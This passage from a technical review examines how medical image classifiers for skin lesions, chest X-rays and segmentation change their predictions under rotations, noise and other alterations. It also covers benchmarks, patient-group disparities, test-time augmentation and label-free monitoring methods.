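Both figures are rough because there were so few lesions. The 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 24% for the altered copies and 21% to 41% for the repeat photographs. The first interval may be slightly too narrow because some of the 101 items may show the same lesion. The team included one or two pictures of each lesion, and the paper calls the items both lesions and images.

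These results do not show that real photographs are twice as disruptive as artificial changes. Only some lesions had repeat photographs, and staff may have taken extra pictures of the ones that worried them, which would tend to lie nearer the threshold. Repeat photographs can also differ more than the altered copies did, for example when only one was taken through a dermatoscope. On the other hand, a lesion with two photographs had only one chance to produce an inconsistent decision, while the altered copies gave it many.

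The repeat photographs show that the editing software is not the only cause of the instability. A tester who has both repeat photographs and altered copies can check whether the classifier's predictions change for the same lesions in both tests. If they do, the tester can use the altered copies to identify patients who need a second photograph or a specialist's opinion.

In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021), Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues tested three common network designs on two sets of images. One set contained artificial changes such as rotation and zoom, and the other contained several real photographs of each lesion. All three designs were "brittle" on both sets, meaning that small changes to the picture could alter the diagnosis.

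They also tried three remedies: additional augmentation in training, averaging predictions over altered copies, and anti-aliasing. Anti-aliasing smooths a network's internal maps before shrinking them, so that a slight shift of the image has less effect on which details survive. All three remedies reduced brittleness without lowering performance, but the improvement on the real photographs was minor, so a developer who tested only with artificial changes would have overestimated the benefit.

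### Why training on altered images was not enough

Young and colleagues had included all four transformations in training, not only rotation. They say the other changed decisions, like the missed melanoma, occurred because training can cover only some of the possible versions of an image.

That explanation is reasonable for rotation but poor for flipping. An image has only one horizontal mirror image, so a network trained with random flips sees both versions many times. Counting the decisions that changed under flipping alone would therefore be a good test of the explanation.

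Another likely cause is that ordinary training compares each picture with its label and never with other copies of the same picture. Suppose a network gives a training melanoma a probability of 0.97 at one angle and 0.99 at another. Both are close to the correct value of 1, so training does little to bring them closer together. For a new, doubtful lesion, the network might output 0.18 and 0.24 at the two angles, since training never required the outputs to agree.

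Young and colleagues propose training on several real photographs of each lesion and changing the network's design. Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image did not raise their models' AUROC, whereas Maron and colleagues found that it reduced brittleness. These results are compatible because AUROC can stay the same while fewer decisions change when an image is altered.

Young and colleagues also found two faults that would have remained even if the ensemble had given every altered copy of an image the same answer. The ensemble was right on 77.2% of the San Francisco photographs, whereas its results on the validation images implied 90.7%. It was also about as confident on pictures of actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage) and seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless warty growths) as on pictures of melanoma, although its training had included neither condition. To find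 such faults, a tester needs labelled pictures from the clinic, including pictures of the other conditions that patients there have.

### A benchmark with hidden answers

Young and colleagues could not release the hospital photographs they used, which makes it hard for others to repeat the test. *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* (Maron, Schlager and colleagues, 2021) provides a set that anyone can download, with 319 dermoscopic images, 194 of melanomas and 125 of moles, all with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. A second version of the set imitates poor-quality pictures, and a third contains small changes for measuring how stable the predictions are. All four networks the team tested were susceptible to both kinds of change.

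The labels are secret, so developers have to send their predictions to the team for scoring. This makes it harder to tune a model to the test, but the benchmark depends on the team continuing to score results. Developers can count changed decisions without the labels if they know which copies come from the same original. Melanomas make up 61% of the lesions, far more than in a clinic that screens the public, so the share of changed decisions could be quite different there.

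### Twenty-four versions of each image

Malik, Yousaf and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring dermoscopic structures for melanoma lesions' classification*, tested networks that look for structures dermatologists use as clues to melanoma, instead of diagnosing it directly. The three structures are a blue-white veil over part of the lesion, dots or globules, and streaks at its edge. Malik and colleagues hoped these would be more stable evidence than colour, size and shape. In support, they cite an earlier study in which artificial changes altered the diagnosis in 3.5% to 12.2% of cases. They credit it to Argenziano and colleagues, but their description closely matches the study of repeat photographs by Maron and colleagues.

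They made 23 altered copies of each test image, giving 24 versions with the original. The geometric alterations were crops, flips, rotations and shears, which slant the picture. The others changed blur, noise, brightness, exposure and colour. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over the three structures, on PH2, a public collection of 200 images:

| Model | Original images | Geometric changes | Other changes |
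|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| VGG-16 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Vision transformer | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Vision transformer with convolutions | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that the plain vision transformer is more brittle than some older networks, since its accuracy fell while theirs held steady or rose. But those older networks had hardly learned the task. In PH2, 82% of the images have no blue-white veil, 85% have no streaks, and the most common answer for dots and globules is right for about 44%. If the test images had the same mix, a program that always gave the most common answer would average about 0.70, which is better than any of the first three networks in the table. An alteration can't lower accuracy much when a model already does worse than a constant guess, so only the results for the two transformers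 are evidence about robustness.

Of those two, the version with convolutions, which process small neighbouring regions together, looks more robust. It also kept an accuracy of 0.97 throughout on a second collection of about 1,000 images, while the plain transformer fell from 0.96 to about 0.90. The evidence from PH2 is weak because the team held back only 40 images, a fifth of that collection, from training.

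One of the alterations turned every picture grey, which is questionable because colour is part of the evidence for one of the structures, the blue-white veil. The figures for single alterations are also hard to interpret. Malik and colleagues report that changing the brightness by up to 10% lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a general model that matches images to captions, by 0.49. CLIP scored only 0.51 on the original PH2 images, so a drop that large would leave an accuracy of 0.02, yet its average over all the non-geometric changes was 0.40.

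Finally, they trained the plain transformer on altered images and averaged its predictions over the 24 versions. On PH2, its accuracy rose to 0.95 under geometric changes and 0.94 under the other changes. They applied both remedies together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. They also used the same list of alterations for training and testing, and the MedMNIST-C results showed how much that can inflate a gain.

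### Changing the skin around the lesion

Changes in rotation and brightness affect the whole picture, whereas *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) altered only the skin around the lesion. Most public collections show mainly light skin, and if one diagnosis appears more often on lighter skin, a network can learn to use the surrounding tone as evidence. To test for this, *CAMEO* kept the lesion and repainted everything else in six synthetic tones, from very light to very dark, following the Fitzpatrick scale that doctors use to record skin type.

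They tested this on 150 lesions with a network trained on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions. For the same lesion, the highest and lowest melanoma probabilities differed by 0.250 on average. In one case, a darker background raised the probability from 0.46 to 0.90 for a lesion that was not a melanoma. The label changed in 19.8% of the 900 combinations of lesion and tone. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 15.8% in San Francisco, which is the share of lesions with any change. Counted that way, the share here would be at least 19.8% and probably higher.

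Some of the changes may have been justified, because the repainting was imprecise. Software located each lesion from the pixels that most influenced the network. On 2,332 images with outlines drawn by dermatologists, its masks had a mean Dice score of only 0.57. The new background must therefore have covered parts of some lesions, and a different answer may be reasonable when part of a melanoma is hidden. Attia and Mukherjee use the test to compare models on identical images, which is safer than using it to estimate how often skin tone alters a diagnosis.

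After the network was retrained with repainted backgrounds, the share of changed labels fell to 5.4% and the average range of probabilities to 0.123. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed (0.848 before, 0.836 after). The backgrounds did not need realistic skin tones. On another set of 342 repainted images, a network trained with random backgrounds classified 81.6% correctly, and one trained with skin tones 81.0%. Part of the gain may come from training on cut-and-pasted pictures, since the same procedure produced the training and test images.

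The results on real photographs of darker skin were much weaker. Of 100 such images, the original network classified 64 correctly and the retrained one 66. A third network, trained on all 6,998 available images without repainting, classified 82 correctly, even though it had been the weakest of the three on the ordinary test images.

Attia and Mukherjee argue that 37 of the 100 photographs are so unlike the training data that it would be unfair to count errors on them against a model. Their accuracy figures imply that the original network classified 13 of these 37 correctly, the retrained one 16, and the network trained on all the images 28. So a network trained on more images from the same collection could classify most of the 37 correctly. Errors on these photographs also matter because the patients need a diagnosis.

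### Skin models in 2026

Developers still train skin classifiers in much the same way as Young and colleagues did. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (2026) describes a system that tries to separate signs of disease from distractions such as hair, ruler marks, shadows and gel, but its standard augmentation consists of horizontal flips, rotations of up to 30 degrees and random colour changes. Rahi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification*, use similar augmentations but rotate images by up to 180 degrees. They state in their methods section that they tested the model under common image corruptions, but they give no results for these tests, although they report accuracy, calibration and processing time in detail.

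*AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) reports that the accuracy of general image-and-text models on dermoscopic images depends strongly on image quality and on the wording of the prompt. Switching to these models may therefore not make skin lesion classification more robust.

A buyer has little reason to assume that a new classifier is stable, though none of this proves that a particular one is unstable. The buyer can ask what share of decisions change, at the threshold the clinic will use, when an image is altered and when a lesion is photographed again. If the seller has no repeat photographs, staff can take two or three pictures of every lesion for a few weeks and run the model on them. The clinic then learns how often its own photography changes the model's answer, without waiting for biopsy results.

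## Comparing models and patient groups under the same alterations

A hospital choosing between models may find that they score about the same on its test images. Running every model on the same altered copies of those images can reveal differences, because some models' scores will drop more than others. The hospital can also split one model's results by patient group to find out, for example, whether a darker exposure causes more missed disease in women than in men.

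### Four networks with similar clean scores

In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Mobarakol Islam, Zeju Li and Ben Glocker compare both models and patient groups under the same alterations. They trained two convolutional networks (DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34) and two transformers (ViT and Swin). For chest X-rays, they trained on 76,205 images from the CheXpert collection and tested on another 38,240, then on images from a second collection, MIMIC-CXR. For skin lesions, they used 52,710 images from five sites in the ISIC archive and kept 40% for testing.

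The alterations raised or lowered contrast, brightness, sharpness and gamma, or added blur. Gamma correction lightens or darkens the mid-greys but leaves black and white unchanged. Each setting came from a standard software library and was the same for every image.

On the unaltered CheXpert films, DenseNet and ViT performed almost identically, with an AUROC for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) between 0.86 and 0.88 in every racial group and both sexes. AUROC stayed mostly stable on the altered films, but sensitivity and the false positive rate at the fixed threshold changed, much more for the convolutional networks than for the transformers. The pattern was similar when the team retrained the models with different random seeds and when they used photographs of films from CheXphoto, so it is unlikely to be an accident of training. The team shows the changes only as graphs, which makes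 the size of the transformers' advantage hard to compare with other studies.

The advantage may not come from the transformer design itself. All four networks began with weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. When Islam, Li and Glocker trained ViT from random weights instead, its AUROC on clean chest films fell by no more than 0.02 in any group, but it lost much of its robustness. A buyer comparing only clean scores would have missed this loss. The researchers suggest that pretraining may matter more than the choice of network, and that the kind of pretraining may matter too.

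Adding gamma, contrast and brightness changes to the training helped DenseNet, mainly against those same changes. ViT was steadier even under alterations that its training had not included. On skin images from some of the five sites, the additional training alterations made the networks less robust. Calibration could also worsen unnoticed: for two sites, DenseNet's calibration error rose under some alterations while its F1 score hardly changed. (F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of positive results that are correct.)

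### Differences between patient groups

An alteration can harm one group more than another without changing the AUROC within either group. Suppose a model finds 79% of pleural effusions in each of two groups, with a false positive rate of 21% and an AUROC of 0.87. A darker exposure then lowers the model's raw scores by 0.3 standard deviations in the first group and 0.6 in the second. If the scores follow bell curves, sensitivity falls to 69% in the first group and 58% in the second. The AUROC within each group stays at 0.87 because all scores in the group fall by the same amount.

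Islam, Li and Glocker found disparities of this kind on chest X-rays, including one for Black patients, an under-represented group that made up 7% of CheXpert. They also report that the additional alterations used in training disadvantaged female patients in some networks, so a remedy that helps on average can still harm a group. These results, too, appear only as graphs.

The paper reports F1 scores for each group on the unaltered images, but these are easy to misread because F1 depends on how common the disease is. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% has an F1 of 0.76 if 40% of patients have the disease, and 0.71 if 30% do. For pleural effusion on CheXpert, DenseNet scored 0.77 for Asian patients, 0.74 for White patients and 0.70 for Black patients. For the label "no finding", the score was higher for Black patients (0.46) than for White patients (0.40). Both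 differences between Black and White patients would be expected if the Black patients in this collection simply had fewer effusions and more normal films. Sensitivity and the false positive rate don't depend on prevalence in this way, so they are better for comparing groups.

The results by age on skin images need checking before anyone relies on them. The main table gives patients over 59 by far the lowest F1, 0.22 for DenseNet compared with 0.43 for the youngest group, but a caption in the supplement describes this group's F1 as higher. Malignant lesions are more common in older people, which would normally raise F1, so the age-group labels may have been swapped.

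Small groups also make it hard to tell a real disparity from chance. In an invented example, a large group includes 1,000 diseased patients. Blurring the images makes a model miss 70 patients it had detected and detect 20 it had missed, so sensitivity falls by 5 percentage points. In a small group with 100 diseased patients, the counts are 11 and 2, and sensitivity falls by 9 points. The fall is 4 points larger in the small group, but the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −3 to 11. The tester should calculate this interval, because a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other don't show that the groups differ.

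### The 2026 chest X-ray challenge

Competition organisers can also compare models by running every entry on the same altered files. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 72 teams registered and 21 submitted final predictions. Task 1 was to identify 30 findings on chest films. The training set had 142,928 films with labels extracted from reports, and the test set had 1,400 with labels reviewed by radiologists. Task 2 used six rare findings that were not labelled in the training data.

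The official ranking used only the original films. As an additional test, the organisers made one altered copy of each film. They enlarged or shrank it by 10%, shifted it by 10% of its size along each axis, and added Gaussian noise with a 50% probability. They drew these settings at random for each film, then used the same altered copies for all models.

The main measure was mean average precision (mAP). To calculate average precision for one finding, the organisers sort the films by predicted probability. At each film that truly shows the finding, they take the share of films down to that point that show it, and they average these shares. The mAP is the mean over the 30 findings. Dong and colleagues give these results for six entries in Task 1, with the original films first and the altered ones second:

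| Entry | mAP | AUROC | F1 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.585 → 0.529 | 0.926 → 0.903 | 0.352 → 0.254 | 0.296 → 0.194 |
| B | 0.483 → 0.443 | 0.919 → 0.878 | 0.316 → 0.256 | 0.267 → 0.202 |
| C | 0.460 → 0.433 | 0.883 → 0.870 | 0.450 → 0.394 | 0.505 → 0.458 |
| D | 0.430 → 0.393 | 0.875 → 0.860 | 0.248 → 0.212 | 0.207 → 0.159 |
| E | 0.395 → 0.302 | 0.859 → 0.756 | 0.095 → 0.065 | 0.061 → 0.040 |
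| F | 0.236 → 0.188 | 0.776 → 0.698 | 0.235 → 0.210 | 0.520 → 0.387 |

The winner's mAP fell from 0.5854 to 0.5292, but the six entries stayed in the same order by mAP. The last column would have been more useful to a hospital most concerned about missed disease, because entry F had the highest sensitivity on the original films but fell behind entry C on the altered ones.

Almost all of the winner's lead over entry B came from five rare findings, including emphysema (average precision 1.000 against 0.121) and hydropneumothorax, air and fluid around the lung (1.000 against 0.013). On common findings the two were level, at 0.734 and 0.736. A single film can determine the score for a rare finding. If only one film in the test set shows the finding, average precision is 1 when the model ranks that film first and 0.5 when it ranks it second. Dropping from first to second lowers the mAP over 30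 findings by 0.017, about 30% of the winner's total fall, but lowers the AUROC for that finding by less than 0.001. Since the organisers made only one altered copy of each film, some of the falls may be due to chance.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Dong and colleagues write that the alterations affected the ranking measures, mAP and AUROC, more strongly, and conclude that the alterations mainly changed how the films were ranked. Islam, Li and Glocker found the opposite, that AUROC stayed stable while the decisions shifted.

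Checking the numbers removes part of the disagreement. In Task 1, sensitivity fell proportionally more than mAP for all six entries. For the winner, mAP fell by 10%, F1 by 28% and sensitivity by 34%. The average fall in F1 over the six entries was 0.051, almost the same as the 0.050 fall in mAP. Task 2 fits the organisers' description better, because mAP and AUROC fell for all three entries listed but F1 rose for two of them.

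Still, AUROC fell in the challenge, by 0.013 to 0.103 in Task 1. One possible reason is that the challenge altered each film at random, whereas the chest film study applied the same setting to every image. Lowering every score equally leaves AUROC unchanged, as with the darkened skin photographs, but lowering the scores of a random half reduces it.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model's raw scores for healthy and diseased films form two bell curves of equal width. They are far enough apart to give the winner's AUROC of 0.926, and the threshold gives its sensitivity of 29.6%. Now let noise lower a film's score by one standard deviation:

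| Films with noise | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.926 | 30% |
| All | 0.926 | 6% |
| A random half | 0.902 | 18% |

The last row is close to the winner's actual results of 0.903 and 19%. The match is weak evidence, because the size of the shift is an assumption and the actual results are averages over 30 findings. But it shows that random application alone could produce both the fall in AUROC and the larger fall in sensitivity.

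According to their protocols, the two studies applied their alterations differently, but neither tested whether this caused the different results. They also had no alteration in common, as one changed contrast, brightness, gamma, sharpness and blur, and the other changed size, position and noise. Noise may hide a small nodule in one film and leave a large effusion visible in another, which would disturb the ranking even if every film received the same amount. An easy way to test whether the method of application matters would be to add the same noise to every film, then to only a random half, and compare the two AUROCs for the same model.

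The choice also depends on which situation the tester wants to imitate. Altering every image in the same way resembles the effect of replacing a hospital's only scanner, while altering a random share resembles normal use, in which some images are worse than others.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models can answer questions about many kinds of image, so researchers have begun to compare them on collections that mix scans, X-rays and photographs. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the newest ones. They used 200 brain MRI scans, 200 chest X-rays and 200 cross-sectional scans of the retina, with disease in half of each set. They altered the images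 with noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping and rotation, but mildly enough to keep them readable.

Average accuracy on the original chest films was 0.604, and it fell by about 10%, to about 0.54, on the altered ones. Guessing would score 0.5 on this set, so the fall removes more than half of the models' advantage over guessing. BiomedCLIP's accuracy dropped from 0.760 to 0.466 on noisy chest films, which is worse than guessing.

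Some alterations raised accuracy. Cropping brain scans raised the accuracy of one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13%, to 0.739, perhaps because the brain then filled more of the picture. The wording of the prompt also had large effects. On chest films with simulated motion, GPT-4o found 81% of the diseased cases when asked for a short structured answer and 33% when asked to reason step by step. A comparison of such models should therefore include more than one prompt and state the exact wording.

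*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 models on 24,894 question-answer pairs, using 18 kinds of alteration. Three radiologists set two strengths for each kind, a milder one that left the diagnostic features intact and a stronger one that made diagnosis difficult but still feasible. Across both strengths, accuracy fell by an average of 3.0 points, to 36.6%. Liu and colleagues describe a "catastrophic collapse" beyond a certain severity. The stronger level lowered accuracy more than the milder one, but the phrase is strong for an average fall of this size.

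The ranking of the models depended on how the researchers averaged the scores. When each of six skills counted equally, GPT-5 scored 64.5% on the altered images and the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 43.8%. When they averaged over types of alteration instead, Qwen3-VL scored 70.0% and GPT-5 67.5%. This is probably because the second average gives most weight to questions about recognising what is in the image, where Qwen3-VL does well, and little to questions about treatment, where it scored 15.4%. The more useful average for a hospital is the one that matches the questions its staff will ask.

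Two benchmarks can also give very different results for the same model. Cui and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best accuracy of five models on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points on altered ones. It fell to about 31%, well behind GPT-4o mini, which went from 50.0% to about 44%. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 2.9 points. The alterations in Cui and colleagues' benchmark reached higher strengths, which may account for some of the gap. The scoring software may also have counted refusals and replies it could not read as wrong answers, as such software often does. Testers who see such a fall should read a sample of the replies and count refusals separately, because a refusal on an unreadable scan may be the right response.

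### What a fair comparison needs

Models should be compared under the same alterations, but preprocessing can change how much of an alteration reaches each one. Suppose a tester adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.16 to a film 2,048 pixels wide. If one system averages the film down to 512 pixels, each new pixel combines 16 old ones and the noise falls to 0.04. If another averages it down to 256 pixels, each new pixel combines 64 and the noise falls to 0.02. The second network looks more robust partly because half as much noise reaches it. The entries in the chest X-ray challenge used inputs from 224 to 768 pixels wide. To compare network designs, a tester should give them all the same input size. A buyer testing a finished system should keep its preprocessing, since the hospital will use it too, but shouldn't attribute the effect of resizing to the network.

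The comparison also needs a list of the alterations each developer used in training. In the challenge, entry B's developers trained it with scaling and shifting, two of the three operations in the test. Five of the six entries, all but F, also averaged predictions over several versions of each film. The table therefore compares whole systems and can't show which network is the most robust.

Changing one thing at a time is more informative, as Cui and colleagues did with two segmentation models. They adapted each model to the same medical images in several ways, including retraining all the weights and using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. They measured overlap as the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area the outlines cover. Altering the images lowered this overlap by an average of 0.048 after LoRA and 0.025 after full retraining.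 Under general alterations, nearly all of the difference came from one model, SAM-Med2D, whose overlap fell by 0.051 after LoRA and 0.019 after full retraining. The falls for MedSAM were 0.025 and 0.021, so the results do not establish that LoRA generally makes models less robust.

Cui and colleagues also attribute to adaptation a much larger fall in accuracy on another task, in which the model draws a box around a named structure. After LoRA adaptation, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 65.4% on clean images to 22.3% on altered ones. They report no result for MedGemma on this task with any other kind of training, so the task itself may be the cause.

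Test images must be new to every model. The challenge organisers repeated their test on 300 films sampled from the training data, and the average fall in mAP was 0.116, more than twice the fall on the proper test set. Teams may have trained on these films, and a network that has partly memorised a film could do well on the original but lose that benefit when the film is altered.

Finally, the size of a fall means little without the scores themselves. Imam and colleagues used their MediMeta-C set to compare CLIP, three medical versions of it, and their own RobustMedCLIP, which they made by adapting BioMedCLIP with 10% of the clean training images. On chest films with three possible labels, accuracy was as follows:

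| Model | Original films | Altered films (average) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.50% | 36.96% | 0.5 |
| BioMedCLIP | 37.50% | 37.97% | −0.5 |
| UniMedCLIP | 37.50% | 38.59% | −1.1 |
| MedCLIP | 41.03% | 38.65% | 2.4 |
| RobustMedCLIP | 60.90% | 50.79% | 10.1 |

RobustMedCLIP's score falls the most, but it is still the best model on altered films. The first three models appear stable because their scores had almost no room to fall. All three scored 37.50%, which is exactly 234 of the 624 films and suggests that each model gave the same answer for every film.

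Imam and colleagues summarise robustness by dividing a model's errors on altered images by CLIP's errors on the same images. This score depends on accuracy as well as stability, so RobustMedCLIP does well on the chest films. But a model can also score well by giving the same answer for every image. On breast ultrasound images from MedMNIST-C, UniMedCLIP had the best score of the five, and its accuracy was 73.08% (114 of 156 images) on the originals and under each of the seven alterations, almost certainly because it never changed its answer. Reporting sensitivity and the false positive rate would have shown this, since a model that always gives the same answer has either 0% for both or 100% for both.

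## Using the spread or the average of predictions on altered copies

Most of the scores described so far need labelled test images, but a hospital has no labels for new scans. It can still run the model on altered copies of each scan and measure how much the predictions disagree.

Disagreement sets a lower limit on the number of errors. As with the skin lesions, each changed yes-or-no decision means an error on either the original or the copy, provided the alteration preserves the label. The error rate on the originals plus the error rate on the copies is therefore at least the decision change rate. If 12% of decisions change, at least one of the two error rates is 6% or more. Disagreement sets no upper limit, because a model that never changes its answer could be wrong about every patient.

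### From altered copies to an uncertainty map

For a segmentation model, the tester can measure disagreement at each pixel. Wang and colleagues derive a way to do this from a simple model of how a scan arises:

X = T(X₀) + e

X is the scan, X₀ is a hidden image of the same anatomy in some other position, T is the movement between the two, and e is noise. Nobody knows which movement and noise produced a particular scan, so they draw plausible values at random:

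1. Draw a transformation T and some noise e. For MRI slices of fetal brains, they used flips, rotations by any angle, scaling by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation about a twentieth of the image's own.
2. Undo both, which gives the image T⁻¹(X − e).
3. Run the network on that image.
4. Apply T to the predicted outline, so that it lines up with the original scan again.
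5. Repeat with new draws, 20 times for the fetal brains and 40 times for brain tumours.

The formula in step 2 subtracts noise, but e is a random draw, not the scan's actual noise, so subtracting it makes the image noisier. In practice, the procedure is ordinary test-time augmentation. The derivation is still useful because it shows that the ranges should come from the variation in how patients lie and how scanners behave.

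Each pixel now has 20 or 40 votes. Wang and colleagues turn these into an uncertainty using entropy:

H = −Σ pₘ ln pₘ

Here pₘ is the share of copies that gave the pixel label m. If all 20 copies agree, H is 0. If they split 18 to 2, it is 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two labels. They chose entropy over variance because variance describes predictions poorly when they fall into separate clusters. With only two labels, as in their experiments, both measures rank the pixels' uncertainty in the same order, because both rise as the vote gets closer to even. With three or more labels, entropy is clearly better, since the variance would depend on how the labels were numbered.

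The volume variation coefficient for a whole organ or tumour is the standard deviation of the volumes of the predicted outlines divided by the mean volume. If the volumes average 50 ml with a standard deviation of 5 ml, the coefficient is 0.10.

### Results on brains and retinas

The fetal brain test covered 1,180 slices from 16 patients, and the tumour test covered 50 patients. Wang and colleagues compared altered copies with Monte Carlo dropout, which varies the network instead of the image. In the examples they show, dropout gave high uncertainty mainly along the edge of the outline, while altered copies also gave high uncertainty across whole regions that the network had wrongly included or missed. Over all the test images, pixels with low uncertainty were wrong less often with altered copies than with dropout. The volume variation coefficient tended to be higher for worse outlines.

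These results support using the spread to decide which outlines a specialist should check. But the graphs reporting them don't show what share of the bad outlines a hospital would catch by checking, say, the most uncertain tenth.

Wang and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or randomness in the image, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model and which enough training data would remove. But part of the spread measures what the network has failed to learn, because a network that handled every rotation perfectly would show no spread across rotated copies of even the poorest scan.

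In *Expert-validated estimation of diagnostic uncertainty for deep neural networks* (2020), Ayhan, Kühlewein and colleagues developed an approach that Ayhan and Berens had introduced two years earlier. They ran a network that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on altered copies of retinal photographs and found that the resulting uncertainty was well calibrated. Experienced physicians also found the uncertain cases difficult, which suggests that the spread partly reflects real ambiguity in the photographs. It also means that the method works best where a doctor would hesitate anyway, and is less informative about easy cases that the network gets wrong.

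### Why steady predictions can be steadily wrong

Suppose a tumour has a volume of 50 ml, but part of it is faint and the network has never learnt to include faint tissue. Rotating the scan doesn't make that part brighter, so the network keeps missing it. Over many altered copies, the predicted volumes average 40 ml with a standard deviation of 2 ml. The volume variation coefficient is 0.05, which looks reassuring, although the network has missed a fifth of the tumour.

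The error has two parts. Let b be the average error over all possible altered copies, here −10 ml, and let σ be the standard deviation from copy to copy, here 2 ml. If the tester averages N randomly altered copies, the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/N

With one copy this is 104, and with 20 copies it is 100.2. The spread across copies measures σ, and averaging reduces the effect of σ, but neither gives any information about b.

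A further problem is that probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly change when an alteration shifts the raw score, as with the obviously harmless moles earlier, so any confident prediction has a small spread, whether it is right or wrong. Before running the model 20 times per image, a hospital should check on labelled images whether the spread finds more errors than a rule that needs only one run, such as sending every case with a probability near the operating threshold to a doctor.

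### Scoring a batch of outlines without reference masks

*MID* (Mask-Image Distributional Divergence), from October 2026, proposes another way to monitor segmentation without labels. The method checks whether a batch of scans and predicted outlines resembles an earlier batch whose outlines were known to be good, rather than whether the outlines for one scan agree.

A general medical image network converts each scan into a list of numbers, and does the same for each outlined structure. The method joins the two lists and compresses them to 128 numbers. It then summarises each batch by the means of these numbers and how they vary together, and calculates a distance between the two summaries. If there were only one number per outline, the distance would be

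(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation in the reference batch, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those in the new one. The full version applies the same idea to all 128 numbers and their correlations.

To test this on poor scans, the researchers used the ROOD-MRI tools to add ghosting, Rician noise and motion to prostate MRI at three severity levels. The reference batch contained clean scans with their reference masks, and each new batch contained altered scans with a network's predicted outlines. For all three artefacts, the distance rose at every level as the Dice score fell. The researchers used reference masks for the altered scans only to calculate the Dice score for comparison, not to calculate the distance.

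However, the method compares images as well as outlines, so the distance can rise even if every outline is still correct. In another of the paper's experiments, livers with reference outlines, scanned on different equipment, scored 0.154, while unused scans from the reference collection scored 0.050, although the outlines were not obviously worse. In the prostate test, the image and the outline changed together, so the score combines both effects. An experiment that damaged only the outlines is a better check of whether the method measures them. There, the distance had a rank correlation of −0.55 with the mean Dice score over 840 combinations of structure, damage and severity, so the two are related, but only loosely.

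The score also depends on the size of the batch. For one fixed comparison, it averaged 1.85 with 10 outlines, 0.92 with 25, 0.34 with 250 and 0.30 with 1,000. A hospital that compared a quiet week with a busy month could see the score rise when nothing else had changed, so it should always compare batches of the same size. Because the score describes a whole batch, it can't identify which patient's outline has failed. It is more useful for deciding when to check a sample of recent scans, and the spread across altered copies can help to choose which ones.

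### Averaging as a remedy

If a robustness test shows that a model changes its answer when an image is rotated or flipped, averaging its predictions over rotated or flipped copies can remove the instability. Suppose a network assigns a melanoma probability of 0.40 to a photograph of a melanoma and 0.20 to its mirror image. The average is 0.30 for both versions, so flipping no longer changes the decision. But if the operating threshold is 0.31, the system now misses the melanoma in both versions, where before it missed only the mirror image. A test that uses the same alterations as the averaging will show excellent stability even in this case, so the tester has to measure accuracy as well.

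The best-known benefit of averaging predictions is a small gain in accuracy. In *Polyp Segmentation with Fully Convolutional Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Bernal and Matuszewski (2020) rotated each colonoscopy image in steps of 15 degrees to make 24 copies. They ran their network on each copy, rotated the predicted outlines back and averaged them. The median Dice score rose from 0.90 to 0.92, and the scores varied less. The network had already been trained on randomly rotated images, so this gain was in addition to any benefit from that training.

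The evidence is weaker than the number of images suggests, because the scores come from cross-validation on 355 images, about 300 of which show just 15 polyps. The network's mean Dice score in the same study was 0.79, far below the median, so it must have done badly on some images, and the median doesn't show whether averaging helped with those. Averaging also takes time. At 0.05 seconds per image, running 24 copies one after another takes 1.2 seconds, which is too slow for live video. A test of this system's stability should rotate the input by an angle such as 7 degrees, because a rotation of 15 degrees produces almost the same 24 copies in a different order.

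Wang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they trained each network both with and without altered images. They combined the copies by majority vote. These are their mean Dice scores for two of the networks:

| Training | Prediction | Fetal brain, U-Net | Brain tumour, 3D U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | Single | 0.903 | 0.873 |
| Unaltered images | Combined copies | 0.916 | 0.886 |
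| Altered images | Single | 0.919 | 0.884 |
| Altered images | Combined copies | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Combining predictions on altered copies raised the score by about 0.01 in every case, about as much as training on altered images did. A developer who can retrain the model would do better to start with retraining, since it is done only once, whereas combining predictions requires the hospital to run the model on extra copies of every scan. Using both methods helps more than using either alone, though by less than the sum of their separate gains. A buyer who can't retrain the model can use only the combined predictions.

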